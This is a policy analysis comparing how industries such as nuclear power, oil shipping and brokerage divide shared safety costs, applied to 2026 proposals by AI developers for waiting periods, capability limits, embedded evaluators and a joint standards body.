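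### Nuclear plants pay by site and by reactor

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded in 1979 after the Three Mile Island accident, charges each member based on how many plant sites and reactors it has. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), these dues paid for most of its $81.6 million budget that year.

A contract clause in Law Insider's *INPO Allocation Method definition* gives a cost-sharing formula that assigns three points for each site with an operating reactor, plus one point for each reactor. A company with two reactors on one site has 5 points, while a company with two reactors on separate sites has 8. The points don't depend on a reactor's earnings. Sites probably count for more than reactors because each site needs its own inspection visit.

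Members also contribute staff. In 2007 about a third of INPO's technical staff were on loan, typically for 18 to 24 months. In 2006 the industry sent more than 600 people on short assignments, many to help inspect other companies' plants.

According to INPO, utilities accepted inspection by their peers because they recognised that each utility's actions affect them all. The terms also made inspection easier to accept. Utilities help write the criteria, and their executives sit on INPO's board. INPO keeps each plant's results confidential, and members agree not to use what they learn for commercial advantage.

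INPO shows its inspection reports to one outsider, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities own together. The insurer's members have authorised INPO to do this. If a utility ignores INPO's findings, INPO's chief executive raises the matter with the utility's chief executive and then, if necessary, with its board. As a last resort INPO can suspend the utility's membership, which would make it harder for the company to get insurance. By 2007 INPO had never needed to do so.

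Every company with a licence to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has always belonged to INPO, which now has 22 members. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91%, and most plants had no such shutdowns. INPO's inspections may well have contributed, but the government was also inspecting the plants, and utilities earn more when their reactors run without interruption.

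The same companies share the cost of a serious accident under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957. Ordinary insurance pays first. If the damage exceeds that coverage, every reactor owner must pay a retrospective premium, due only after an accident. When the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 109-99* appeared, this premium could reach $95.8 million for each of 103 reactors, which together with the insurance came to $10.2 billion. A 5% surcharge could raise the total to about $10.7 billion, the Act's limit on the industry's liability.

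From November 2018, the maximum premium was $131.056 million per reactor for each accident, with no more than $20.496 million due in any year, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Updates Price-Anderson Secondary Layer Protection* (2018). A company with ten reactors could owe $1.31 billion, spread over more than six years, for an accident at another company's plant. The Act requires an adjustment for inflation every five years, so the current maximum should be higher.

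The maximum premium is the same for every reactor, however well its owner runs it. The formula gives each owner a reason to care about safety at other plants, but it does not reward owners whose own plants are safer. There is also little evidence of how it works in practice, since even Three Mile Island did not trigger the premiums.

### Oil importers pay by the tonne

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds pay for damage from tanker spills when the shipowner's liability does not fully cover it. Governments agreed on the first of the Funds in 1971, four years after the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off England. The main one today, the 1992 Fund, has 123 member states, according to IOPC Funds' *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

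Member states manage the Funds, but oil companies finance them. Any entity that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude and heavy fuel oil by sea in a year must contribute (IOPC Funds, 2025). Its payment depends on how much oil it receives and is not adjusted for how safely the oil was transported.

In November 2025 the member states set a total levy of £34.5 million, including £8 million for the Fund's general costs and smaller claims, according to ISCO's *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings*. IOPC Funds' *Contributing Oil Received in the Calendar Year 2024* (2026) lists India as receiving the largest share of the oil, 17.27%, followed by Japan with 9.95%. Importers in India should therefore pay about £1.4 million of the £8 million.

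The Fund charges separate levies for large spills. By 2022 it had charged importers £131.5 million for the *Hebei Spirit*, a tanker that spilled oil off South Korea in December 2007, and then credited £7.3 million back to them, according to IOPC Funds (2023). It divided the bill in proportion to the oil each importer had received in 2006, the year before the spill, so no company could reduce its share by importing less afterwards. The charge came to about 8.7 pence per tonne, so a company that had received 10 million tonnes owed roughly £870,000, whichever member state it was in.

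Shipowners and oil importers also have to divide the cost between themselves. Under an agreement between the 1992 Fund and the main group of shipowners' insurers, the two sides review the split every ten years. If either has borne more than 60% of the total cost of claims, they take corrective measures, according to Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds*. The next review is due in 2026. A rule like this should make a permanent agreement easier to reach, since neither side has to fear that a bad split will last for decades. Fearon's model suggests that this fear makes lasting deals slow to negotiate.

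The Funds depend on governments to report how much oil each company received, and some of the quantities they use are estimates. They also cannot always collect what members owe, as Lloyd's List's *Sanctions stopping Iran paying into oil spill fund* reported. A newer fund that provides extra compensation treats every member state as if it had received at least a million tonnes of oil, and the state itself pays for any shortfall. Countries that import little oil must therefore still pay for the extra cover.

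### Equal shares in the Gulf of Mexico

On 20 April 2010 the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. Oil escaped for 87 days before BP, which operated the well, capped it. The US Government Accountability Office reported in *Interior Has Strengthened Its Oversight of Subsea Well Containment* (2012) that few devices for capping a deepwater well existed at the time.

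Three months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, ExxonMobil, Shell, Chevron and ConocoPhillips announced that they would spend $1 billion on equipment to contain future blowouts. *Oil groups form $1bn spill response unit* (McNulty, 2010) reports that each would initially invest 25%, or $250 million. BP was not a founder, but it agreed in September to provide its own containment equipment as part of its plan to join, according to ExxonMobil.

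The founders set up the Marine Well Containment Company to run the system. By the end of March 2011 it had ten members with equal shares and votes, according to *Marine Well Containment Company* by its chief executive, Massey (2011). gCaptain's *Apache joins Marine Well Containment Company* (2011) reported that members that joined later also had to share the development and operating costs. If the ten divided the first $1 billion equally, each paid $100 million, and each founder saved $150 million by admitting the others.

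The body's owners pay equal shares of the cost. Companies that do not want to join can pay for access one well at a time, as Massey (2011) told Congress in *Gulf of Mexico*. The founders planned to base these fees on how much a company drills in the Gulf, according to LSU Center for Energy Studies' *The Marine Well Containment System* (2010).

Equal shares are easier for large companies to afford. The first group's ten members drilled about 70% of the deepwater wells in the Gulf between 2007 and 2009. In December 2010, many independent operators formed a second group around ships belonging to Helix Energy Solutions, which had helped contain the Deepwater Horizon spill. It had 23 members by April 2011, according to Helix's chief executive, Kratz (2011), in *Gulf of Mexico*. He did not say they formed it because of the price of joining the first group, but $100 million would have been a lot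 for a small operator. The independents may also have wanted equipment that was ready sooner.

Both groups still exist. By 2012, government officials had watched tests of all the capping devices in approved plans, but GAO found that the officials had no regular schedule for inspecting the devices.

### Brokers pay by revenue and activity

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, writes and enforces rules for American brokers. It is the model for the standards body that AI developers were discussing in 2026. FINRA's predecessor dates from 1939, after Congress allowed brokers to regulate themselves under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

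FINRA receives no money from taxpayers. According to its filing in the Federal Register (2024), most of its income comes from fees on a firm's revenue, trading and registered staff, and each fee reflects a driver of regulatory costs. FINRA (2026) expects operating revenue of $1,623 million for 2026, about 20 times INPO's 2007 budget.

Under FINRA's *Fee Adjustment Schedule*, a firm pays $1,200 on its first $1 million of revenue and a percentage of the rest. A firm with revenue of $10 million owes $17,643 in 2026 and will owe $21,720 in 2028. FINRA's *Section 1 Member Regulatory Fees* also lists an annual fee of about $200 for each registered employee and a trading fee of a small fraction of a cent per share.

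FINRA can raise its fees without each member's agreement. A firm that objects has little choice but to pay, because federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to be members. FINRA (2024) planned to collect more than 90% of the extra money from its current fee increases in 2026 or later, so that firms had time to budget. In March 2026 it returned $100 million to its members, according to The DESK's *FINRA returns US$100 million to members, 17 months after announcing fee hike*.

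### Three formulas for a $100 million budget

Suppose three AI developers, Large, Middle and Small, set up a safety body that costs $100 million a year. Their annual revenues are $60 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion, respectively. Small trains very capable models, while Middle mostly sells less capable ones. An assessor estimates that Large creates 50% of the risk, Middle 10% and Small 40%. All these numbers are invented.

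| Formula | Large pays ($ million) | Middle pays | Small pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Shares by revenue | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Shares by risk | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Average of the three | 47.8 | 24.4 | 27.8 |

Large prefers equal shares, Middle prefers shares based on risk, and Small prefers shares based on revenue. Each can defend its choice as fair, as A and B could when they argued over division rules.

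A majority vote between the three formulas would not settle the matter, because each formula would lose to one of the others. Middle and Small would vote for shares by revenue over equal shares, Large and Middle for shares by risk over shares by revenue, and Large and Small for equal shares over shares by risk. If the three held only two votes, the formula left out of the first vote would win, so they could end up arguing about the order of voting instead.

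FINRA adds several fees together instead of relying on a single measure. In the example, the average of the three formulas is every developer's second choice, and it would beat each of the three formulas in a vote. But the developers could argue over how much weight to give each formula. Any two of them could also vote to move some of their costs onto the third, so a body like this probably needs a rule that makes the formula hard to change.

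Equal shares could also drive Small away. If Small refused to pay $33.3 million and the budget stayed the same, Large and Middle would pay $50 million each. Large would still pay less than the $60 million it would owe if shares were based on revenue to keep Small in. But the body would have no control over a developer that creates 40% of the risk. When independent oil companies formed their own group, they bought equipment that could also contain a blowout, but a second AI safety body with weaker tests would not give the same protection.

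Another problem with dividing the cost by risk is that someone has to measure the risk. The nuclear and oil bodies count reactors or tonnes, which are easy to check, rather than judging how dangerous each company is. AI developers could similarly base each share on the computing power used for training. That would avoid arguments over an assessor's judgement, but a developer that learned to train dangerous models with less computing power would pay too little.

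### What made agreement possible

| Body | Earlier disaster | Pressure from government | Consequence of staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Three Mile Island, 1979 | A presidential commission and an existing regulator | Difficulty getting insurance |
| Price-Anderson pool | None | Act of Congress | No licence for a large reactor |
| Oil pollution funds | *Torrey Canyon*, 1967 | International treaty | Importers in member states must pay by law |
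| Marine Well Containment Company | Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | A drilling ban, then permits that required containment | No permit without another way to contain a blowout |
| FINRA | The stock market crash of 1929, for its predecessor | Federal law | No dealing with most of the public |

Companies took the initiative in founding two of the five bodies, INPO and the Marine Well Containment Company. In both cases they acted within a year of a disaster, while the government was considering what to do about their industry. The other three are based on laws or treaties that specify who has to pay. Competitors did not agree to share a safety cost without government pressure in any of the five cases.

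The nuclear industry agreed to a way of dividing accident costs without a disaster to prompt it. In 1957 Congress wanted private companies to build reactors, but they were reluctant because a single accident could bankrupt them. They accepted the Price-Anderson Act because it limited their liability. In 1975 Congress added retrospective premiums, which all reactor operators pay if the damage from an accident exceeds the primary insurance.

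The government's role is clearest in the Gulf. ABC13's *Big Oil plans rapid response to future spills* reported that after the spill the government suspended deepwater drilling, members of Congress criticised the industry for being unprepared, and oil companies' share prices fell. The ban ended in October 2010, but from November the Department of the Interior checked that companies had access to containment equipment before it let them drill. It issued the first permit under the new guidance on 28 February 2011, 11 days after the Marine Well Containment Company's first system was ready. According to GAO, every operator that received a permit under this policy had a contract with at least one of the two containment groups.

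In bargaining-model terms, the government worsened the disagreement point. A company could not drill without equipment, so companies lost drilling time for as long as they argued over the bill. The permits also enforced payment, since a company that stopped paying for access to the equipment would have trouble getting its next permit.

Such pressure works less well if companies don't know what would satisfy the government. Kratz told Congress that uncertainty over what officials would accept had been a major obstacle to persuading oil producers to pay for a solution. He had a reason to blame the government, because he wanted permits sooner, but his claim is plausible because companies cannot easily divide a bill before they know what they have to buy.

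The oil companies also had to deal with antitrust law. Four weeks after announcing their venture, they notified the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, according to the Federal Register's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2011). Under that act, notification can in certain cases limit what a successful antitrust plaintiff recovers from such a venture to its actual losses, instead of the usual three times as much. Notification might not protect a joint waiting period, because paying a rival to delay a product is harder to defend than paying jointly for emergency equipment.

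Insurers matter most in the nuclear industry. Utilities need insurance, so insurers give INPO a strong threat that its members do not have to carry out themselves. Liability for other companies' accidents also gives utilities a reason to support inspections, but it was probably not the main reason they founded INPO. The retrospective premium was then only about $5 million per reactor, and a second serious accident could have led to much stricter regulation or plant closures, which would have cost the utilities far more.

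These five cases cannot show how often a disaster leads to an agreement, because industries that failed to agree after a disaster left no comparable body to study. But like the standards disputes, they suggest that companies agree more easily when they cannot carry on as before without a deal.

### Sharing money and sharing delay

Members of these bodies mostly share financial costs, which are often small compared with their business. The oil funds' general levy for 2022 was about 0.4 pence per tonne, while a tonne of crude sells for hundreds of pounds. Every large importer in the member states pays the same rate, so the levy hardly affects which of them is ahead.

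Under proposals for AI safety, developers would also give up time, and perhaps their rank in the market. Suppose Large's next model would add 10% to its annual revenue of $60 billion. Each week of delay would then cost it about $115 million, more than the safety body's annual budget. Middle and Small might also use the delay to catch up, which could cost Large far more than the lost sales. Even if the developers agreed on a budget formula within days, they might still be unable to agree on who should wait.

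Besides collecting money from its members, INPO sends inspectors into their plants and presses them to change how they work. But most American utilities sold electricity in separate territories when they founded INPO, so a weakness found at one plant gave the others little competitive advantage. When some utilities later began to compete, INPO continued to exclude certain cost and marketing data from what members share. AI developers compete directly, so the trade secrets that inspectors see would be harder to protect.

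The oil companies lost time after Deepwater Horizon, but they never had to negotiate over how to divide the loss, because the government suspended deepwater drilling for all of them at once.

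## What proposed AI safety rules would cost each developer

AI developers have to agree on how to divide the time lost to joint safety measures or let a government decide. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed rules that would divide it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked Congress for a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside each company, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on the most capable models. A few hours later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may surpass people. Each rule would mainly burden a different kind of company.

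### Waiting before a new model can help build the next

Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model builds its successor without human involvement. Under his proposal, a developer that trains a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60–90 days before using it to improve later models. A government agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

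Anthropic is trying a 14-day pause on capabilities research on itself. The rule covers "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" and forbids "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Häggström (2026) quotes this wording in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and calls the period far too short.

Both versions let the company sell the new model, but they delay its research. A 60-day wait sets that research back by less than 60 days because the company can keep using its previous model. If each new model makes research 20% faster than the last one did, 60 days of work with the old model would take 50 days with the new one, so the company loses 10 days. With a 14-day wait, it loses just over two days.

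For the same reason, the rule gains less time for safety than it seems to. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added the waiting period to an existing forecasting model of how AI will speed up its own development. In their forecast, a 60-day wait after each new AI model delayed superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. In September, Amodei had written about the benefits of gaining an extra year or two. A waiting period long enough to gain that much time would presumably make developers give up much more research.

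Which developer loses the most research time depends on which models trigger the wait. In the invented example below, new models make each company's research 44% faster over a year. The leader and a close follower each get this gain from two models, while a third company gets it from eight smaller improvements. The table shows how many days of research each company loses in a year to 60-day waits.

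| | Every new model triggers a wait | Only a gain of at least 10% does | Only a model better than any rival's does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, 2 models a year | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Close follower, 2 models a year | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Frequent releaser, 8 models a year | 21 | 0 | 0–21, depending on how often it takes the lead |

A company that releases models often loses almost no extra research speed, because it loses less with each wait. The threshold for requiring a wait matters much more. A rule that ignores small gains exempts the third company entirely and gives the other two a reason to split a large improvement into several small ones. An agency could prevent this splitting by adding up a company's gains since its last wait.

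Google may be the closest real example of a frequent releaser. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Outsiders do not know how much each model sped up Google's research, so they cannot tell which would have triggered a wait.

Anthropic's 14-day rule resembles the last column of the table if "the frontier" means the best model from any company. In the example, a 60-day law written that way would shorten the leader's lead by 20 days a year, which is a lot because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The gaps between companies would hardly change if every company had to wait after every new model. A leader therefore has good reason to insist that followers wait too, but a follower can reply that its models add no new danger.

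The 20% gain in research speed per model is a guess, and the true figure could be higher. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. About 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI, according to Tech Trenches. If each new model made research a third faster, a 60-day wait would set a developer back 15 days instead of 10.

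### What a six-week delay costs Anthropic

Anthropic is delaying pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, by six weeks and may extend the delay in January. This is a larger sacrifice than its 14-day rule. Smaller research projects continue in the meantime, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), so the company loses less than six weeks of progress. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

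Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, allows a rough estimate of what delaying a model would cost the company. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, which is about $630 million a week. If the next model would add 10% to revenue, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $380 million in sales. If it would add 50%, the delay would cost about $1.9 billion. Nobody outside the company knows which assumption is closer, and Anthropic may not know either.

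Idle chips could add to the cost. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all of it is available, which Anthropic expected in December. Six weeks at that rate comes to about $4.3 billion, but the true loss should be much smaller because Anthropic can use the chips to serve customers or do other research while it waits.

A developer's largest loss may be its lead over rivals, which is also the hardest loss to estimate in dollars. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. On his reading, Anthropic also told investors that it would accept embedded evaluators even if its rivals did not, but that other forms of pacing have to cover the whole industry.

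Anthropic has reasons to overstate the cost in both documents. A company protects itself from lawsuits by warning investors of every risk it can think of, and an essay calling for restraint is more persuasive if the author's company has made sacrifices. In the essay, Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. He had earlier given the example of its Mythos model, which he said Anthropic held back from February to June, probably losing much of a lead of several months. An outsider would need to know what rivals had developed but not yet released at the time to check that claim.

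The dates of the training delay are just as hard to check. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The prospectus did mention a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. There is less reason to trust the 14-day rule, because Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety research and has not said that anyone will check which projects use the new model.

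Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI, but the rise does not establish that investors expected the delay to cost the company little. A widely followed group of share indexes was adding Anthropic at the close of trading that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares whatever they thought of the essay.

### Limits on capability

NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI's memo sets out two principles. The first is that superintelligence should be subject to limits on how smart it becomes relative to people, though these limits could rise over time. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The test for the first threshold would focus on whether people can monitor what a model is doing.

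The memo gives no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body, so the burden on each developer depends on details that nobody has settled. Suppose the leader reaches a threshold today, with one company 3 months behind and another 12 months behind, and needs 4 months to develop and demonstrate the safeguards.

If the leader then shares its safeguards and the follower can use them immediately, the follower waits only one month and catches up with the leader. The third company does not wait and ends up 8 months behind instead of 12. If the leader keeps its methods secret and the others start work only when they reach the threshold, all three wait 4 months and the gaps stay the same. A capability limit can therefore give the leader a commercial reason to hide safety research that would help everyone. Rivals could weaken that reason by starting their own safety work early.

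A company whose model is already above the limit could lose the most or gain the most, depending on how the rule treats existing models. If the company has to withdraw the model, it loses existing sales as well as future ones. If the rule exempts existing models, the company keeps a product that nobody else may match until they show adequate safeguards.

Altman and Brockman argue that shared standards would stop cautious companies from falling behind less cautious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026). Their example is OpenAI's pause in September, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety. By their own account, this came at a "real competitive cost". They also complain that they had to decide without knowing whether other developers followed similar standards.

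OpenAI proposes measuring capability by perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. A model that gives each correct piece a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has conceded that developers calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare.

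One likely reason is that models divide text into pieces of different lengths. Suppose one model splits a word into two pieces and gives each a probability of 1/4, so its perplexity is 4. Another treats the word as one piece and gives it a probability of 1/16, so its perplexity is 16. Both models predict the word equally well. If a legal threshold depended on perplexity, each developer would want it calculated in the way that kept its own model on the permitted side. OpenAI says it will publish its perplexity over time even though the figures are commercially sensitive.

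Amodei's fifth principle has a similar aim. According to UA.News, he describes two possible laws. One would limit the computing power companies spend on making models more capable. The other would block models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards. He prefers the second. A limit on computing power would most restrict the company with the most chips, while a capability threshold would most restrict the company with the best model. These may be different companies, and a company that gets more capability out of each chip should prefer the limit on computing power.

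### Audits and evaluators inside the company

Three of Amodei's principles concern outside scrutiny. Developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and a regulator could block models it found too dangerous. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic's earlier proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, asked developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to review their tests and risk reports.

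Much of this work costs about the same whatever the developer's size. If it cost each company $50 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.15% of its annualized revenue in early 2026, while a developer with annual revenue of $500 million would pay 10%.

Critics therefore suspect that large companies want such rules to keep out competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means companies shaping their own industry's rules to suit themselves. Albergotti (2025) argues in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei sincerely believe in the danger. Even if they do, they could still gain from the rules they support.

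Amodei told critics that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones. He said many of the rules it has supported apply only to the most advanced models or exempt companies whose revenue or training spending is below a certain level (Fortune, 2026).

Such exemptions answer the objection for most start-ups, which are far from the frontier, but they help less when a company is about to reach it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that rules for frontier developers who can afford large legal teams let the established companies "close the club behind them", in Freedom Bunker's paraphrase. A newcomer would have to start paying the $50 million just as it became a serious competitor, perhaps before it had much revenue.

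The choice of exemption also affects safety. Under a revenue limit, a well-funded start-up with few customers could train a dangerous model and still be exempt. A limit on training costs would miss a company that found a cheaper way to train such a model. Exempting less capable models tracks the danger most closely, but someone has to test each model to find out whether it is exempt.

The companies could instead pay evaluators from a common fund and base contributions on revenue, as FINRA does with some of its fees. If a fund of $100 million covered Anthropic and the smaller developer in the example, the smaller one would pay about $1.5 million instead of $50 million. Each company would still have to provide the staff time that evaluators need and bear the risk that they reveal trade secrets.

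That risk has already limited what evaluators can see. Mowshowitz welcomes Anthropic and OpenAI's September promises of employee-like access, but says neither company has fully kept them because protecting intellectual property makes full access expensive. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic gave METR access but then redacted from the published report most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz also thinks a developer could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without revealing much, so the requirement would place the greatest burden on the companies that take it most seriously.

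For a large company, the fees matter far less than the power to block a model, and Anthropic's own proposals have differed on that power. Under a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress before the text leaked in October, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and it would have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, whereas the November essay proposed letting states go further than federal law. Anthropic would probably have had fewer models blocked under the draft than under the rules in the essay.

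### Staff and computing power for safety work

More than 100 Anthropic employees were moving to safety work at the time of the delay, and the company says it had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from teams that train models or run them for customers. If 150 people each cost $1 million a year, the total of $150 million would be less than 0.5% of Anthropic's revenue. Losing the work they would otherwise have done on the next model matters more, and a company with only 300 engineers could not spare 150 of them.

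A rule could instead require every developer to use the same percentage of its computing power for safety. The cost would then rise with the developer's size. For Anthropic, each 1% of the capacity it rents from SpaceXAI is worth about $31 million a month. The rule would also favour developers that already spend a lot on safety, since they would have less to change. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic devotes "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing risks, which is too vague to compare with another company's efforts.

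Any such percentage depends on what counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems during its delay. These fixes make its models harder for a rival or a foreign government to steal, so they are partly an investment in the business. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, from Boston 25 News, reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists damage to its reputation and stricter regulation as possible results of safety incidents. A company that counts all its security and safety work as a sacrifice for the common good therefore overstates what it gives up.

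### When a weak rule makes a product less safe

An example with invented numbers shows how a weak safety rule for specialists can backfire, as in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. A general developer and the specialist that adapts its model split revenue equally, and each point of safety adds $20 million to that revenue. A company that raises safety by *s* points pays *s*² million dollars.

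| Rule | General developer adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | General developer's profit ($ million) | Specialist's profit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 10 | 75 | 75 |
| The specialist must bring the total to 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 80 | 16 |
| The general developer must add 6 and the specialist must bring the total to 12 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 84 | 84 |

Without a rule, each company adds five points of safety, because a sixth would cost it $11 million and bring in only $10 million. When the law requires the specialist to bring total safety to eight points, the general developer adds nothing and earns $5 million more, while total safety falls by two points. The third rule makes the product safer and both companies richer, because neither can leave the work to the other.

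The paper proves that both effects occur in a broad class of such games. A rule can backfire only if it is weak, meaning that it demands no more safety than the companies would have provided anyway. A rule that applies only to the general developer never backfires. Amodei's proposals apply to companies that build general models, so the paper's analysis gives no reason to expect them to backfire.

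The model also has little bearing on exempting a smaller rival, because rivals don't usually finish each other's products. Exemptions could do a different kind of harm if customers and researchers moved to the exempt companies.

### Who would pay under each rule

The table compares the costs to developers that a rule covers, except where it mentions an exemption.

| Rule | Who pays most | Who pays least | How well the cost is known |
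|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days before a new model can help build the next | The leader, if only record-setting models count | Followers, or frequent releasers if small gains don't count | Poorly, because it depends on how much each model speeds up research |
| Delay before training a new model | A developer that was ready to start | A developer that was not ready anyway | Rough estimates for Anthropic, from its revenue and rental contracts |
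| Limit on capability | The company at the limit, or one above it that has to withdraw its model | Companies far below it | Hardly at all, since nobody has set a threshold |
| Risk reports, testing and evaluators | The smallest company covered, as a share of revenue | Exempt companies, then the largest ones | Fees and staff time are measurable, but the cost of exposed secrets or a blocked model is not |
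| Staff moved to safety | Companies with few engineers | Companies whose existing safety staff count | Anthropic's own headcounts, which nobody has audited |
| Fixed share of computing power for safety | The company with the most chips, in dollars | Companies that already meet the requirement | Chip costs are partly public, but what counts as safety is open to dispute |

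## The talks among AI developers up to December 2026

Between June and early December 2026, leading American AI developers called for a slower pace, planned a common standards body and signed a voluntary accord with the White House. They did not announce a joint waiting period or any other common limit on pace. The companies negotiate in private, and outsiders know about the talks mostly through unnamed sources. The companies' reasons for not agreeing on more are therefore much harder to establish than what they announced.

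### Calls for a slowdown

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. According to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), several well-resourced developers in more than one country would also have to stop on the same terms. They would have to settle what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides, all of which affect who waits and for how long.

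Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body on 14 July. Developers would share new models with it up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He hoped it would be running before the end of the year. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reported that the body could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks. Amodei preferred a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a model's release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the two designs.

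Two weeks later, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei, Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI's chief scientist) and Shengjia Zhao (Meta's chief scientist). They wanted the American government to back an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording.

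The statement left open who would slow down, which probably made it easier for employees of rival companies to sign. In a post on X, Amodei said Anthropic would prefer to slow the very best models and let developers that are catching up continue. He said this would hurt the leading companies' business interests.

On 12 September, Amodei published his first essay on pacing. He proposed three steps: evaluators inside each company, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The others replied quickly, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote an hour later that Amodei was right. Altman agreed about 90 minutes after that. That evening, Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

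The four men had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, but none had said how much slower or who should slow down. David Sacks, by then a former White House official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, their statements were a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season trick.

### A standards body without the government

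Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had begun discussing a standards body before Amodei's essay appeared, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on Hassabis's idea.

At first the developers wanted federal oversight. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for a body under the Securities and Exchange Commission, which also oversees FINRA, the brokers' regulator. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the proposal in July, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Fortune (2026). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy date Bloomberg's report to three days after Hassabis published his plan, so the government was considering a design similar to his almost from the start.

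Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. In late September, unnamed people told The Information that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave a target launch date of the end of 2026 or early 2027, slightly later than Hassabis had hoped.

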